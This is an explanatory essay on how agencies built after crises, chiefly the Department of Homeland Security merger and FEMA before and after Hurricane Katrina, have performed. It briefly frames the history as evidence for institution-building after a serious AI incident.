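# How agencies created in haste after crises have performed, and what that implies for AI

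## Why governments build agencies after disasters, and how to judge the results

A crisis-built agency is a public or industry body created, merged or split because of a disaster and within about two years of it. Congress founded NASA in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the Transportation Security Administration about ten weeks after the hijackings of September 11, 2001. The British government replaced Public Health England during the Covid-19 pandemic.

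The record of such bodies is probably the nearest evidence there is on whether governments could build a competent institution after an alarming AI incident. People who work on AI risk call such an incident a warning shot if it is serious enough to alert governments but not catastrophic. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open problems how to come out of an AI emergency with "robust solutions rather than shallow, local patches". Interpreting the older cases requires care about what kind of body each crisis produced and what would count as that body working.

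### What a crisis can produce

The word "agency" covers at least four different responses:

- A merger puts existing units, with their staff and powers, under one roof. The Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed 22 agencies, is the usual example.
- A split separates jobs that one agency used to do together. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the US Interior Department broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and policed drilling safety.
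- A new body with new powers does what no public agency could do before. After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress set up a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies, a job that the profession had until then done for itself.
- An industry body is one that firms pay for and use to set and police standards for one another. American nuclear operators founded one after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

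Mergers and splits reorganise existing people and powers, and a government can carry one out without hiring more inspectors. Real cases are often mixed, since a law that merges agencies may also give them new powers, so it helps to ask how much each reform added capacity and how much it only rearranged what was there. Structure does seem to matter in itself. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) traces its effects on how regulators behave and perform, down to individual employees.

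Two kinds of trouble recur. Mission conflict occurs when an agency's goals compete for its staff, money or attention. Cuellar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* recounts how legislators from both parties, fearing such conflict, tried and failed to keep the Coast Guard out of Homeland Security to protect its environmental and safety work. Mergers make mission conflict more likely because the merged units keep their legacy mandates, the duties they had before the move.

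Capture means that a regulator serves those it regulates instead of the public. For example, an oil regulator might waive a safety test because drilling companies find it expensive. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of theories about how legislatures shape agencies, reports the argument that an agency regulating a single industry is especially receptive to that industry's views. If so, splitting an agency can relieve mission conflict but raise the risk of capture, because each new agency deals with fewer outside groups.

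### How a disaster opens the way for a law

Most proposals for a new agency fail in ordinary times. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon explained the exceptions by describing three parallel streams: problems that officials recognise, solutions that experts have worked out, and the political mood. A proposal gets onto the government's agenda when the three meet in a brief "policy window". *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) lists crises and accidents among the things that open these windows. Researchers call such a crisis a focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a strict definition, under which a focusing event is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, its harm falls on an identifiable place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same moment.

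The chance to change policy lasts about as long as the press and the public follow the disaster and the recovery. Birkland's conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) suggests looking for effects over two years, but acknowledges that some fade quickly and others take much longer.

Much of what governments enact soon after a disaster was proposed before it. Robert Higgs, an economist who has written against the growth of government since the 1980s, gives an account of how this happens that is useful whatever one thinks of his politics. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs (2009) describes officials turning first to plans that opponents had blocked, then to schemes that lobbies had long promoted, and only then to new ideas. He calls the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 mostly a collection of provisions that the Justice Department had wanted for years. In his account,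 the public demands that the government "do something" but has no definite idea what, and each organised group may drop its objections to the others' favourite measures in return for its own. *Crisis bureaucracy*, Cohen's study of the Homeland Security merger, adds that politicians use the occasion to force changes in areas that have little to do with the disaster. Proposals that are ready therefore have an advantage, whether or not they address what went wrong.

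Disasters do not always lead to policy change. DeLeo and colleagues observe that school shootings in the United States capture attention but seldom change policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest test, covering 85 countries between 2007 and 2015. Governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk. The study compared changes in those scores with the number of floods, storms and other hazards in each country, and with the deaths, people affected and economic losses. About 63 countries reported improvement, but those that had suffered more than usual did not improve more, and if anything improved slightly less.

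That result concerns recurring natural hazards and relies on self-assessed scores, so it does not apply straightforwardly to a new kind of shock. It is still a reason for caution about the evidence, because a list of agencies built after crises leaves out the disasters after which governments built none.

Attention also does not lead directly to a statute. Signé describes later versions of Kingdon's model that separate an agenda window, which ends with politicians committed to acting, from a decision window, in which parties and veto holders decide what that commitment will involve. The bargaining in the decision window determines an agency's structure.

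### Two reasons to expect a poor design

The political scientist Terry Moe gave a famously bleak account of the bargaining in a 1989 chapter, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*. Its main claim, as quoted in the graduate students' notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, is that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

In Moe's account, interest groups that win a new agency try to protect it from future opponents. If environmental groups win a new regulator, for example, they know that a hostile president or Congress will eventually come to power. They therefore write rigid rules into the agency's statute, limit the number of political appointees, staff it with professionals who will resist interference, and give courts a large part in its decisions. These protections also make the agency slower and less flexible, and the groups would not have chosen them on technical grounds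 alone.

The losers still have votes to trade. In return, they ask for rights to present evidence, appeal and delay. They also ask for ways for politicians to intervene in the agency, and for a duty to justify decisions with "objective" assessments of their consequences. Moe thinks they want the agency to work badly. The president, who wants control, then adds another layer of structure. Moe's example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US regulator of workplace safety. Labour unions, unsure of future governments, burdened it with awkward devices to force it to act, and business obtained a fragmented set of arrangements around it. Moe adds that the choices made in this first period normally last longer and matter more than any that follow.

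The regulators that Moe studied owed little to any single disaster. A crisis plausibly changes the bargain by making opponents reluctant to be seen blocking the response. They concede the agency but fight over its structure, and later over its budget and leadership, when fewer people are watching. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the crash of 2008. Mick Mulvaney, who had sponsored a bill to abolish the bureau, later led it and, according to *Administrative Sabotage*, moved to cripple it.

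Moe's theory may explain too much, since almost any clumsy procedure can be read as sabotage. Gersen points out that public comment periods and similar requirements also serve fairness and openness. Designing an agency's structure to produce a certain result also does not always work. Gersen cites a 1998 study by Balla of the Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran the Medicare programme. If legislators could rig an agency through its procedures, the comment process should have favoured the intended beneficiaries of a new payment system. But the agency responded more to physicians who expected to lose fees.

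Other work questions whether a messy structure is a failure. *'Securing' the Nation* (Cuéllar 2009), a history of the Federal Security Agency from 1939 to 1953, finds that presidents used the vagueness of the word "security" to build support for welfare and regulation, which fits badly with the theory that agencies are designed to fail. *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability* (Foarta 2022) presents a formal model in which a politician divides a programme between a capable, independent agency and a weaker one under his control. Voters cannot see how much spending is needed, but they can see which agency gets the money, and they do best by rewarding politicians who give more of it to the independent agency. In this model a patchwork of strong and weak agencies helps voters, but it also makes programmes bloated and hard to change.

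Higgs also argues, in *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* (2009), that governments in a crisis treat fact-finding and debate as luxuries they have no time for. They count the visible benefits of acting but neglect drawbacks that appear later, and they take advice from the officials whose policies may have helped cause the crisis. When a policy disappoints, he writes, its sponsors conclude that it needed more money. He adds that formal changes, even hasty ones, tend to become entrenched.

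He draws this as a ratchet with five phases: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment, and normality again. Government shrinks during retrenchment, but it ends up larger than before the crisis and larger than it would have become on its earlier path. Econlib, an online economics library, cites New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War, as an example, but also notes that much of the wartime expansion was reversed.

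After a crisis, people write an agency's founding statute in a hurry, then live with its mistakes for a long time and may never go back to fix them. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, says that governments put little effort into the handover from crisis teams to ordinary policy teams, which leaves longer-term problems unresolved.

Higgs's case has two weaknesses. He measures the size, scope and power of government, not how well an agency does its job, and permanence is a merit in a policy that works. He may also overstate how long agencies last. Gersen calls the belief that they live forever simply untrue, because governments often close or restructure them. Gersen also sees a benefit in haste, because a deadline can get work out of an agency that would rather delay. But on Gersen's account, unreasonable deadlines also make bad decisions more likely, and courts or legislatures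 then have to undo them.

### The case for acting in a crisis

People who favour legislating after a disaster can draw on Higgs's own description of normal politics. He says that nearly every substantial proposal has organised opponents, who are usually strong enough to block it or weaken it badly. He likens the result to a logjam that only a flood can shift. Higgs thinks the logjam protects liberty, but anyone who thinks a blocked reform was needed can conclude from his description that it will pass only in a crisis.

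American oil spill law is a good example for this side. Congress had been deadlocked for years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, and DeLeo and colleagues credit the act with substantial changes in how the country prevents and responds to spills. A crisis can also strengthen an existing agency. Foarta cites the US Food and Drug Administration, whose handling of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, helped it build a reputation for scientific competence and, over time, gain some independence.

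The disagreement depends largely on what would happen without the hasty agency. Higgs has the stronger argument if a better agency would follow three years later, but a flawed agency may be worth having if the alternative is none at all. The oil case also suggests that a law can be passed quickly without being designed quickly, because legislators had argued over spill policy long before the accident. Lead time, measured from the triggering event to a milestone such as the law's passage, the agency's opening or its competent operation, can therefore make an agency look more improvised than it was.

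### Measuring performance

Passing a law after a disaster is weak evidence that policy has improved. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many post-disaster laws just send more money to existing institutions without closely examining whether existing policy works. The number of new rules is not much better as evidence, because it can miss large differences in outcomes. *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) describes a study of 80 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic in which federal and centralised states changed policy in similar bursts, but federal states had significantly higher death rates.

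The public cares about outcomes such as deaths, spills or bank failures, but these depend on luck and other people's behaviour as well as the agency's work. Gersen gives the example of a rule that requires automatic seatbelts. Drivers may disconnect the belts, or feel safer and drive more aggressively, so a sensible rule can produce a poor result. Rewarding agencies for good outcomes and punishing them for bad ones is therefore an imperfect way to control them.

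Tests measure an agency's work more directly. In a covert test, undercover testers try to carry a mock weapon or bomb through a checkpoint. The result depends on how well the testers know the procedures, and it doesn't measure how many attackers the checkpoint deterred. A small sample also leaves the detection rate uncertain. If screeners catch 14 of 20 mock weapons, the true rate could plausibly be anything from just under 50 to about 85 percent.

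Audits are broader in scope. In the United States they come mainly from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, and from inspectors general, the independent auditors and investigators inside federal departments. Auditors are good at finding missing plans, weak accounts and broken promises, but less able to judge whether an agency would cope in a crisis. More auditors also produce more findings. Every two years GAO updates its High-Risk List of federal activities that are vulnerable to waste or failure or need transformation. A listing may therefore reflect how hard the job is as well as how badly it is being done.

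Staff surveys can reveal problems that outsiders miss, such as contempt for managers or confusion about priorities. But low scores can also come from poor pay or night shifts, and high scores are compatible with capture, because a regulator that never challenges its industry is a pleasant place to work. Cost is the easiest measure to obtain, but an agency's budget leaves out the burden on everyone else, including passengers' time in queues and firms' paperwork. A budget can also rise after failure as easily as after success.

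### The counterfactual problem

All these measures have to be compared with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the new agency. The difference between the two is the agency's effect, but for rare disasters the counterfactual is usually missing. A year without an attack does not show that the agency prevented one, because most years before it existed had no attack either.

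A record without attacks is weak evidence that an agency works, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that major attacks come at random, on average once in ten years, and that a good agency would halve the rate. The chance of a year without an attack is about 90 percent with a useless agency and 95 percent with a good one. Over ten years, the chances are 37 and 61 percent. A decade without an attack is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under the good agency, and the ratio would reach twenty to one only after about sixty years without an attack. A single attack would not prove the agency useless either, since even a good one would suffer an attack every twenty years on average.

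Timing makes the comparison even less reliable. Governments create these agencies just after an unusually bad event, so the following years would probably look better whatever governments did. Other things also change at the same time. After September 11, for example, airlines reinforced cockpit doors and passengers became more willing to fight back.

Critics of crisis measures, like their defenders, rely on claims about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed. Higgs objects that officials assume things will get worse unless they intervene. His ratchet argument also relies on such a claim, because it compares the size of government with the size it would have reached on its earlier trend.

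Investigators can partly remedy this by looking at similar bodies that did not go through a crisis, or at smaller events that happen often enough to count, such as minor spills and unplanned reactor shutdowns. The small events are informative only to the extent that they share causes with the large ones. For example, a drilling rig's crew can have an excellent record on falls and crushed fingers and still lose control of the well.

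## Merging 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security opened in early 2003 with 22 agencies and about 180,000 employees. The merger was the largest and most complex US government reorganisation since the creation of the Department of Defense half a century earlier. Auditors began monitoring the department before most of its agencies had joined, so its record is unusually good evidence of the problems a hurried merger causes and how long they last.

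### From a White House office to a department

At first, President George W. Bush preferred a small coordinating office to a new department. On October 8, 2001, four weeks after the attacks, he created the Office of Homeland Security in the White House and appointed Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania, to run it. Ridge controlled no agencies but said his closeness to the president gave him all the authority he needed.

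The Congressional Research Service's history *Homeland Security* recounts how other officials resisted Ridge's plans to consolidate the border agencies and share intelligence more widely. The Pentagon suspended air patrols over New York without consulting him, and the attorney general announced a possible threat to banks on his own. Ridge refused to testify before Congress, which annoyed the committees that controlled his budget.

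Senator Joseph Lieberman had introduced a bill for a full department within days of the office's creation. The White House resisted the idea until the following April, when the budget director, Mitchell Daniels, hinted to senators that Bush might change his mind. On April 23, 2002, a group began drafting a plan. Its main members were Daniels, Ridge, the White House chief of staff Andrew Card and the White House counsel Alberto Gonzales. Bush announced the plan on June 6, so the group had only about six weeks to work it out, although the idea of a department had been before Congress for eight months.

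The House passed the bill in July 2002. The Senate stalled over the civil service protections and bargaining rights of the department's employees, and the two sides settled only after the November elections. Bush got most of what he wanted and signed the Homeland Security Act on November 25. By the next summer hardly anyone opposed the department itself, and its budget passed the House by 425 to 2 and the Senate by 93 to 1. This fits the suggestion that after a disaster, opponents accept the new agency and fight over its terms.

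Congress gave the department 60 days to start work. Ridge took office as its first secretary on January 24, 2003, and most of the agencies transferred in March, almost 18 months after the attacks. *Securing the Future* (2011), a study by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, draws largely on interviews with people who built and ran the department. In it, Thad Allen, the Coast Guard's chief of staff when the department started, recalls that Ridge walked into a double cubicle in a transition office and that the Coast Guard gave him a card so he could travel.

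### Paul Light's forecast

On June 25, 2002, less than three weeks after Bush's announcement, the political scientist Paul Light told a congressional subcommittee that the case for a department was compelling, because so many agencies needed coordination and a shared strategy. But he thought the president's version went too far (Light, 2002, *Assessing the Department of Homeland Security*).

Light's rule of thumb was that a merger should combine only agencies that share at least half of their mission. The Customs Service, the immigration service, the Border Patrol and the new airport security agency met that standard. The Coast Guard did not, since by its own estimate only a quarter of its duties concerned homeland security. Nor did the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had become a high performer in the 1990s by giving up civil defence to concentrate on natural disasters.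 Light would have left FEMA where it was and built the department around border security, intelligence analysis and infrastructure protection, with the option for Congress to add more agencies later.

He also warned that a merger does not repair broken agencies, and that an agency that works well may stop working well after a move. He expected Congress to keep rearranging the department, because he could not find one reorganisation in seventy years that had been left unchanged. He advised against letting the secretary design a new personnel system from scratch, because employees would spend their first days wondering what it meant for them.

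The warning about broken agencies has held up well. The Partnership for Public Service notes that the immigration service, Customs, FEMA, the Coast Guard and the airport security agency each brought at least one major management problem to the department, in staffing, computer systems or accounts. More than twenty years later, auditors still find problems with the department's computer systems and accounts.

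Light's prediction of further reorganisation was fairly easy to make, and it came true almost at once. The national stockpile of medicines, which he had been willing to leave with the health department for the time being, moved to Homeland Security and returned to the health department in 2004. Michael Chertoff, the second secretary, began reorganising the headquarters soon after he arrived in 2005.

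The evidence for the half-mission rule is less clear. The rule fits the case of FEMA, whose place in a department focused on terrorism was still unclear when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. But agencies that passed Light's test suffered too. The department broke up Customs and the immigration service, which Light had considered natural partners, and rearranged their functions into three new agencies. Stephen McHale, then deputy head of the airport security agency, said this began before headquarters had organised itself. He also estimated that the merger delayed his agency's plans for its second, third and fourth years by at least twelve months. A shared mission probably makes a merger more worthwhile, but on this evidence it does not make one easy to carry out.

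### Joining the back offices

Much of the early work was mundane. Janet Hale, the first under secretary for management, had to obtain a list of all 180,000 employees and make sure they got paid. The agencies' old parent departments had supplied them with more than 2,000 services, and Hale said it took three years to sort out who would provide each one and who would pay. The Coast Guard's list alone had more than 170 items, including passports, telephone switching and a shuttle bus to the Metro.

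**Personnel.** The department inherited 15 basic and 12 special pay systems, seven payroll and benefit systems, 19 systems for assessing performance and 17 unions. Congress allowed it to replace these systems with a modern one of its own, which Bush had wanted and Light had advised against. Managers expected to introduce the new system within months, but the department and the government's personnel office did not issue final rules until February 2005. Unions sued, and courts blocked parts of the rules on labour relations. Walker (2008), then head of GAO, told Congress in *Department of Homeland Security* that five years after the merger the department still had to develop the performance-based pay planned for the new system.

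**Finance.** For fiscal year 2007, the department's auditor could not give an opinion on its accounts and found seven serious ("material") weaknesses in its financial controls. The department received its first "clean" opinion, meaning that the auditor found its accounts fairly stated, for 2013, a decade after it opened. Currie's 2025 testimony for GAO, *Department of Homeland Security*, counted twelve clean opinions in a row up to 2024.

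In those twelve years, however, the department never got a clean opinion on its internal controls, the checks meant to make its figures reliable. It can apparently produce accounts that satisfy an auditor, but its systems can't be relied on to get the next set right. FEMA was still using six separate systems for finance and purchasing in 2025. The department aims to have gone two consecutive years without a material weakness by November 2029, 26 years after the merger.

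**Computer systems.** Allen complained that the department had no separate team for everyday technical needs, so its chief information officer was called when a senior official's BlackBerry stopped working. Allen thought the officer should have been working out how to share intelligence at the border. By 2007 the department's plan for its technology workforce fully or partly addressed all 27 practices recommended in federal guidance, but GAO found that the department had made limited progress in carrying it out. In fiscal 2023 the department's inspector general reported six deficiencies in information security, including a failure to fix vulnerabilities promptly. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025) counts 43 recommendations that the department had not carried out as of July 2025.

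Purchasing is one of the few areas where a benefit of the merger can be put in dollars, since a large department can bargain for lower prices. In fiscal 2023 the department coordinated about $18 billion of its $22.5 billion in spending on common goods and services, and it recorded savings of $502 million, just under 3 percent of the coordinated spending. The department supplied these figures itself, and some of the agencies might have pooled their purchases without merging.

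The department's supervision of contractors was weaker. Federal policy required closer oversight of contractors whose advice could sway government decisions, but in 2007 GAO found that most of the department officials it interviewed did not know this. By then the department was also struggling with SBInet, a planned border surveillance system that it cancelled in 2011. But SBInet is poor evidence against the merger, because the Border Patrol would also have found such a system hard to buy if it had stayed in the Justice Department.

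Turnover at the top slowed this work. Ridge, his deputy and the inspector general were all leaving by the end of 2004. When Chertoff arrived, 26 people reported directly to the secretary. His deputy, Michael Jackson, said that they replaced all but five or six of them within about six months, partly because some were tired and others were not fully committed to the new organisation. Chertoff then held regular meetings of the agency heads, which began to turn them into a team. In the Partnership's view, formal authority alone had not done this.

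### GAO's yardsticks

GAO estimated from its earlier work on mergers and acquisitions that a large organisation needs at least five to seven years to transform itself successfully. It said this applied even to organisations with an easier task than the department's. Counting from March 2003, the department could have finished between 2008 and 2010 at the earliest, and it took longer. Legislators can therefore expect a department merged after a disaster to be busy with its own reorganisation during the years when the public most fears a repeat.

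In August 2007 GAO published a review of the department's first four years. GAO assessed the department's progress on specific actions that laws, presidential directives and the department's own plans called for. The review covered five areas of management and nine of the department's mission, such as border and port security. The department had made more progress on its mission than on its management, which GAO attributed to an initial focus on protecting the country.

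Those priorities were easy to defend in 2003, but they also help explain why the back offices took so long. Walker warned that weak management would eventually limit what the department could do. The review recorded only whether the department had taken the required steps and did not measure whether the country was safer as a result.

GAO added "Implementing and Transforming DHS" to its High-Risk List in January 2003, when the department had barely begun to exist, so the listing was at first a forecast based on the size of the job and the known problems of the incoming agencies. GAO kept it on the list in 2005 and 2007, partly because the department had still not fully integrated its management systems. As of February 2008, the department had not completed the corrective action plan that GAO asks of every listed agency.

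GAO has since narrowed the entry to computer systems and financial management in recognition of the department's progress. In 2025, GAO added a separate entry for federal disaster assistance. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the secretary dated July 20, says that both areas remain on the list.

According to the letter, the department has 507 open recommendations from GAO, 39 of them priority. There were also 39 priority recommendations in May 2025, but the department then implemented five, and GAO dropped two as no longer valid and added seven. The department had implemented 86 percent of the recommendations GAO made to it five years earlier, compared with 77 percent across the government. Its open total is high partly because GAO examines it closely, and GAO made about 900 recommendations in the department's first five years alone.

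### Morale

The Partnership for Public Service also ranks federal agencies as places to work, using a survey of their employees. The department came 29th of 30 large agencies in both 2005 and 2007, and 28th of 31 in 2010. Employees gave it low marks for leadership, teamwork and matching their skills to its mission.

Some of the causes plainly came from the merger. At first, much of the headquarters staff was on loan from the component agencies. Frances Townsend, a White House adviser on homeland security under Bush, said these employees did not know who would decide their promotions. She also remembered a plan for common uniforms, which she thought would make the whole Border Patrol quit.

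It is hard to tell how much of the low morale the merger caused. The Partnership's index dates from 2003, the year the department opened, so it has no baseline from before the merger. Guarding a border or searching luggage may also produce low scores in any department. A fair test would track the same units before and after the move, along with similar units that did not move.

The most recent figures are even weaker evidence about the merger. In August 2025 the Office of Personnel Management cancelled the official survey of federal employees. The Partnership for Public Service ran its own survey that November and December and received 11,083 responses from 30 agencies. The department scored 26.1 out of 100 for engagement and satisfaction, compared with 32 for the government as a whole.

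These scores are not comparable with those from earlier years, even though the index has the same name. The Partnership did not have the staff lists and full demographic data that the government uses for its survey. It opened the questionnaire to all federal employees and weighted the answers to make them as representative as possible. Unhappy employees may have been more eager to respond, and weighting by staff characteristics would not necessarily correct for that.

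Comparisons within the 2025 survey are safer, and suggest that recent politics had a large effect. The State Department, which was not merged after September 11, scored 20.1. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had suffered drastic cuts, scored 8.1. Across the government, 58 percent of respondents said their engagement had worsened since late 2024. Homeland Security's 2025 score is therefore weak evidence about the merger Congress approved in 2002. The rankings from 2005 to 2010 are better evidence, because the disruption was recent and Townsend and others could describe how it affected staff.

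### Whether the merger was worth it

Most of the people the Partnership interviewed for its 2011 study thought creating the department was the right decision and worth the effort, though they acknowledged eight years of turf wars, confused responsibilities and management failures. Several blamed the speed of the merger more than the idea. Ridge thought a private company would have had a year or a year and a half to prepare for one like it. Senator Susan Collins, a sponsor of the law, said Ridge was setting up the department in the middle of a crisis and could not start slowly.

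Many of these witnesses had designed or run the department, so they have reason to think well of it. Their best argument is what happened to the White House office that came before it. Ridge had tried to coordinate the agencies without controlling them, and within months they were ignoring him. If the realistic alternative to the merger was keeping that arrangement, the department's faults look more tolerable.

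Yet in 2004 Congress tried another kind of coordination, with more legal backing than Ridge had. It created a director of national intelligence to oversee 16 intelligence agencies without moving them. The director's office also met resistance and turf wars, and it had four directors in about five years. In 2008 its inspector general found that most of the intelligence employees interviewed could not clearly explain what the office was for. The Partnership concluded that neither design had produced the integration its supporters wanted.

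That comparison suggests that some of Homeland Security's trouble came from making proud, long-established agencies work together, which is hard under any arrangement. The merger also required combining seven payroll systems and taking over thousands of services from other departments, which the director of national intelligence did not have to do. But it gave the secretary of homeland security formal power to issue orders and replace managers, which Chertoff used to some effect.

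Light's narrower department might have been better than either. It would have merged the border agencies, where the case for a merger was strongest, and left FEMA where it was. Nobody can show that it would have worked, but Light proposed it before the vote and pointed out that Congress could enlarge it later.

Some legislators now want to undo the merger. On October 13, 2026, Representative Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Reimagining Safety Act. The bill would abolish the department along with its immigration enforcement and border agencies, and set up a Department of Community Safety (Ramirez, 2026, *Ramirez Introduces the Reimagining Safety Act, Legislation to Dismantle DHS, Abolish ICE*). It would also repeal the 2002 Act and move airport security, the Coast Guard and other functions to different authorities (Zhang, 2026, *Rep. Delia Ramirez Introduces Landmark Bill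 to Abolish DHS, ICE, and CBP*). In an interview that June, Ramirez had described major components becoming standalone bodies with more independence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation*).

Her complaint is mainly about how the department treats immigrants and dissenters, and has little to do with payrolls or audits. She argues that Congress gave the department too broad a mission and too much power after a national trauma. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes first. If a later Congress takes up the idea, someone will have to divide the staff, contracts and computer systems that the department spent two decades trying to join. Light's warning would apply again, because there is no particular reason to expect an agency that works badly in the department to improve by leaving it.

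## What the merger did to disaster relief and the Coast Guard

Light had named FEMA and the Coast Guard as poor fits for the new department, so they are the obvious places to look for mission conflict. After 2001 the Coast Guard spent much less time on some of its older work, and in 2005 FEMA failed badly at disaster relief. But parts of both declines began before either agency joined the department, so the merger is only partly to blame.

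### FEMA before 2003

President Jimmy Carter created FEMA itself by merging five agencies in 1979, and GAO still found it fragmented four years later (Hogue and Bea, 2006, *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization*). In 1991 GAO found that FEMA generally did what the law required, but was not ready to take over when a disaster overwhelmed a state. A year later, Hurricane Andrew overwhelmed Florida. Thousands of homeless people searched for food and water for days, and President George H. W. Bush bypassed FEMA and sent his transportation secretary to coordinate the relief.

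FEMA performed well in the years after that. James Lee Witt, its director from 1993, abolished the directorate for national security emergencies and reorganised the staff around natural disasters. President Clinton brought him into the cabinet in 1996. By 2000 a study was citing FEMA as a model of how to turn an agency around, though it also criticised FEMA's financial management.

FEMA had started to lose this position before September 11. George W. Bush left its director out of his cabinet in 2001, and that May he told the agency to set up an Office of National Preparedness. The merger then put the secretary of homeland security between FEMA's head and the president. The Homeland Security Act required FEMA to prepare for all hazards but did not make it a distinct body within the department, so the secretary could break it up.

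### What FEMA lost inside the department

*A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House committee's report on the response to Hurricane Katrina, gives the best account of the next two years. Bush had wanted FEMA to manage all the department's preparations for terrorism, but Congress divided the work between FEMA and an office from the Justice Department with close ties to the police. Ridge then moved most of the grants for states and cities to that office too. In September 2003 Michael Brown, FEMA's head, warned Ridge that separating preparation from response could make the response "ineffective and uncoordinated", but Ridge overruled him.

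The grants came with conditions that favoured preparing for terrorism over other disasters. Alabama ran about 50 disaster exercises a year, and its officials said the rules required them to include terrorists in almost all of these. New Orleans asked for cheap aluminium boats to rescue people from floods, and the department refused. But a GAO review in July 2005 found that 30 of the 36 capabilities the department wanted local responders to have would be useful in any kind of disaster. Although the conditions were a nuisance, and worse than that in the case of the boats, much of the money bought things that a flooded city could use.

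FEMA also lost control of the plan it would have to carry out. The 2002 Act gave FEMA the job of writing a single national response plan, but the department passed the work to the Transportation Security Administration, which relied on a contractor. After complaints about the draft, the department moved the work to the secretary's own staff. The finished plan added several coordinating posts and centres, which worked poorly during Katrina.

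The decline in staff probably mattered most. When Katrina struck, about 500 of FEMA's roughly 2,500 positions were vacant, and eight of its ten regional directors were serving in an acting capacity. Many veterans would have reached retirement age regardless of the merger, but morale was also among the worst in the government. FEMA's national response team once had about 125 hand-picked members who trained together. It lost its funding after 2002, and senior field officials told Brown in June 2004 that the teams were unprepared. The committee found no sign that anyone acted on the warning.

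The amount of money FEMA lost is disputed. Brown claimed that its operating budget had permanently fallen by 14.8 percent. Department officials denied any cut, and said the money had either moved with functions transferred elsewhere or gone unspent, including $30.6 million from the 2002 Winter Olympics. But the department's own breakdown lists a general reduction of $34 million in 2004 to pay for departmental management, which gives Brown's claim at least some support.

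### Hurricane Katrina

Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005. The House committee concluded that FEMA's problems with staff, training and organisation had made its poor performance in a disaster of that size "all but inevitable". It also acknowledged that the response was in some respects larger than any FEMA had mounted before and might have been enough for a smaller storm.

Some of the failures have little to do with the merger:

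- **Leadership.** The national plan had an annex for catastrophes, under which Washington would send help without waiting for states to ask. The department did not use it, and later explained that it thought the annex applied only to disasters with little or no notice. Officials in an independent FEMA could have misread a plan too.
- **State and local government.** The mayor of New Orleans ordered a mandatory evacuation only on the day before landfall. Louisiana officials had also declared themselves satisfied with the supplies FEMA placed in advance, which proved far too small.
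- **Scale.** The storm produced major disaster declarations in three states and destroyed the communications that local responders relied on. Rumours of violence then caused many of the roughly 1,000 FEMA employees heading for New Orleans to turn back.

Chertoff's plan to move FEMA's remaining preparedness work to a new directorate could not have caused the disaster, though critics later blamed it. He announced the plan in July 2005, but it did not take effect until October 1, a month after the storm. Even Light endorsed the plan while the response was still under way.

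The investigators drew different lessons. Representative Tom Davis, who chaired the House inquiry, wrote for the Ripon Society that the plan to put FEMA in the department had "clearly failed". A Senate inquiry recommended replacing FEMA with a new agency that would stay in the department, where it could draw on the Coast Guard and national communications systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA*, the senators thought independence would not fix weak leadership or a lack of resources. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that FEMA had never had the means to handle a catastrophe on Katrina's scale.

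The Heritage argument fits GAO's 1991 finding. An independent FEMA would probably have kept more of its experienced people and written a plan its staff understood, but it would still have been a small agency built to support state governments, and in this disaster those governments could not cope. William Carwile, who led FEMA's work in Mississippi, made a similarly limited claim that trained teams would have made "some difference".

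FEMA had been in the department for more than a year when a run of hurricanes hit the Southeast in 2004, and it handled them fairly well. The president of the state emergency managers' association told Congress in April 2005 that this success depended on older programmes, and that FEMA would fail in a similar season five years later if nothing changed. If he was right, an agency can perform well for a while using skills it no longer maintains, so a good first year after a merger is poor evidence that the merger is harmless.

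### The 2006 repair and FEMA today

By April 2006 members of Congress had introduced nine bills to reorganise disaster relief, seven of which would have made FEMA independent again. Congress instead kept FEMA in the department and reformed it. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, passed that October, returned most preparedness work and grants to FEMA and made it a distinct body that the secretary could no longer rearrange at will. It also let FEMA's administrator advise the president directly and required administrators to have experience in emergency management. The Act reversed much of what Ridge and Chertoff had done, as well as Congress's own decision in 2002 to divide the grants.

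FEMA's record under the new arrangement has been uneven. With the same structure in place, it did better after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 than after Hurricane Maria in 2017, when it ran short of staff and supplies in Puerto Rico.

GAO put federal disaster assistance on its High-Risk List in February 2025, mostly for reasons that go beyond the department. The number of disasters costing at least $1 billion rose from 14 in 2018 to 27 in 2024, according to Currie's 2025 testimony for GAO, and Congress appropriated at least $448 billion for disaster assistance over ten years. More than 30 federal bodies share the work of recovery, each with its own rules and timetables. GAO also found that FEMA had too few qualified staff to meet demand. Moving FEMA out of the department would not by itself reduce the number of disasters or of federal bodies involved in recovery.

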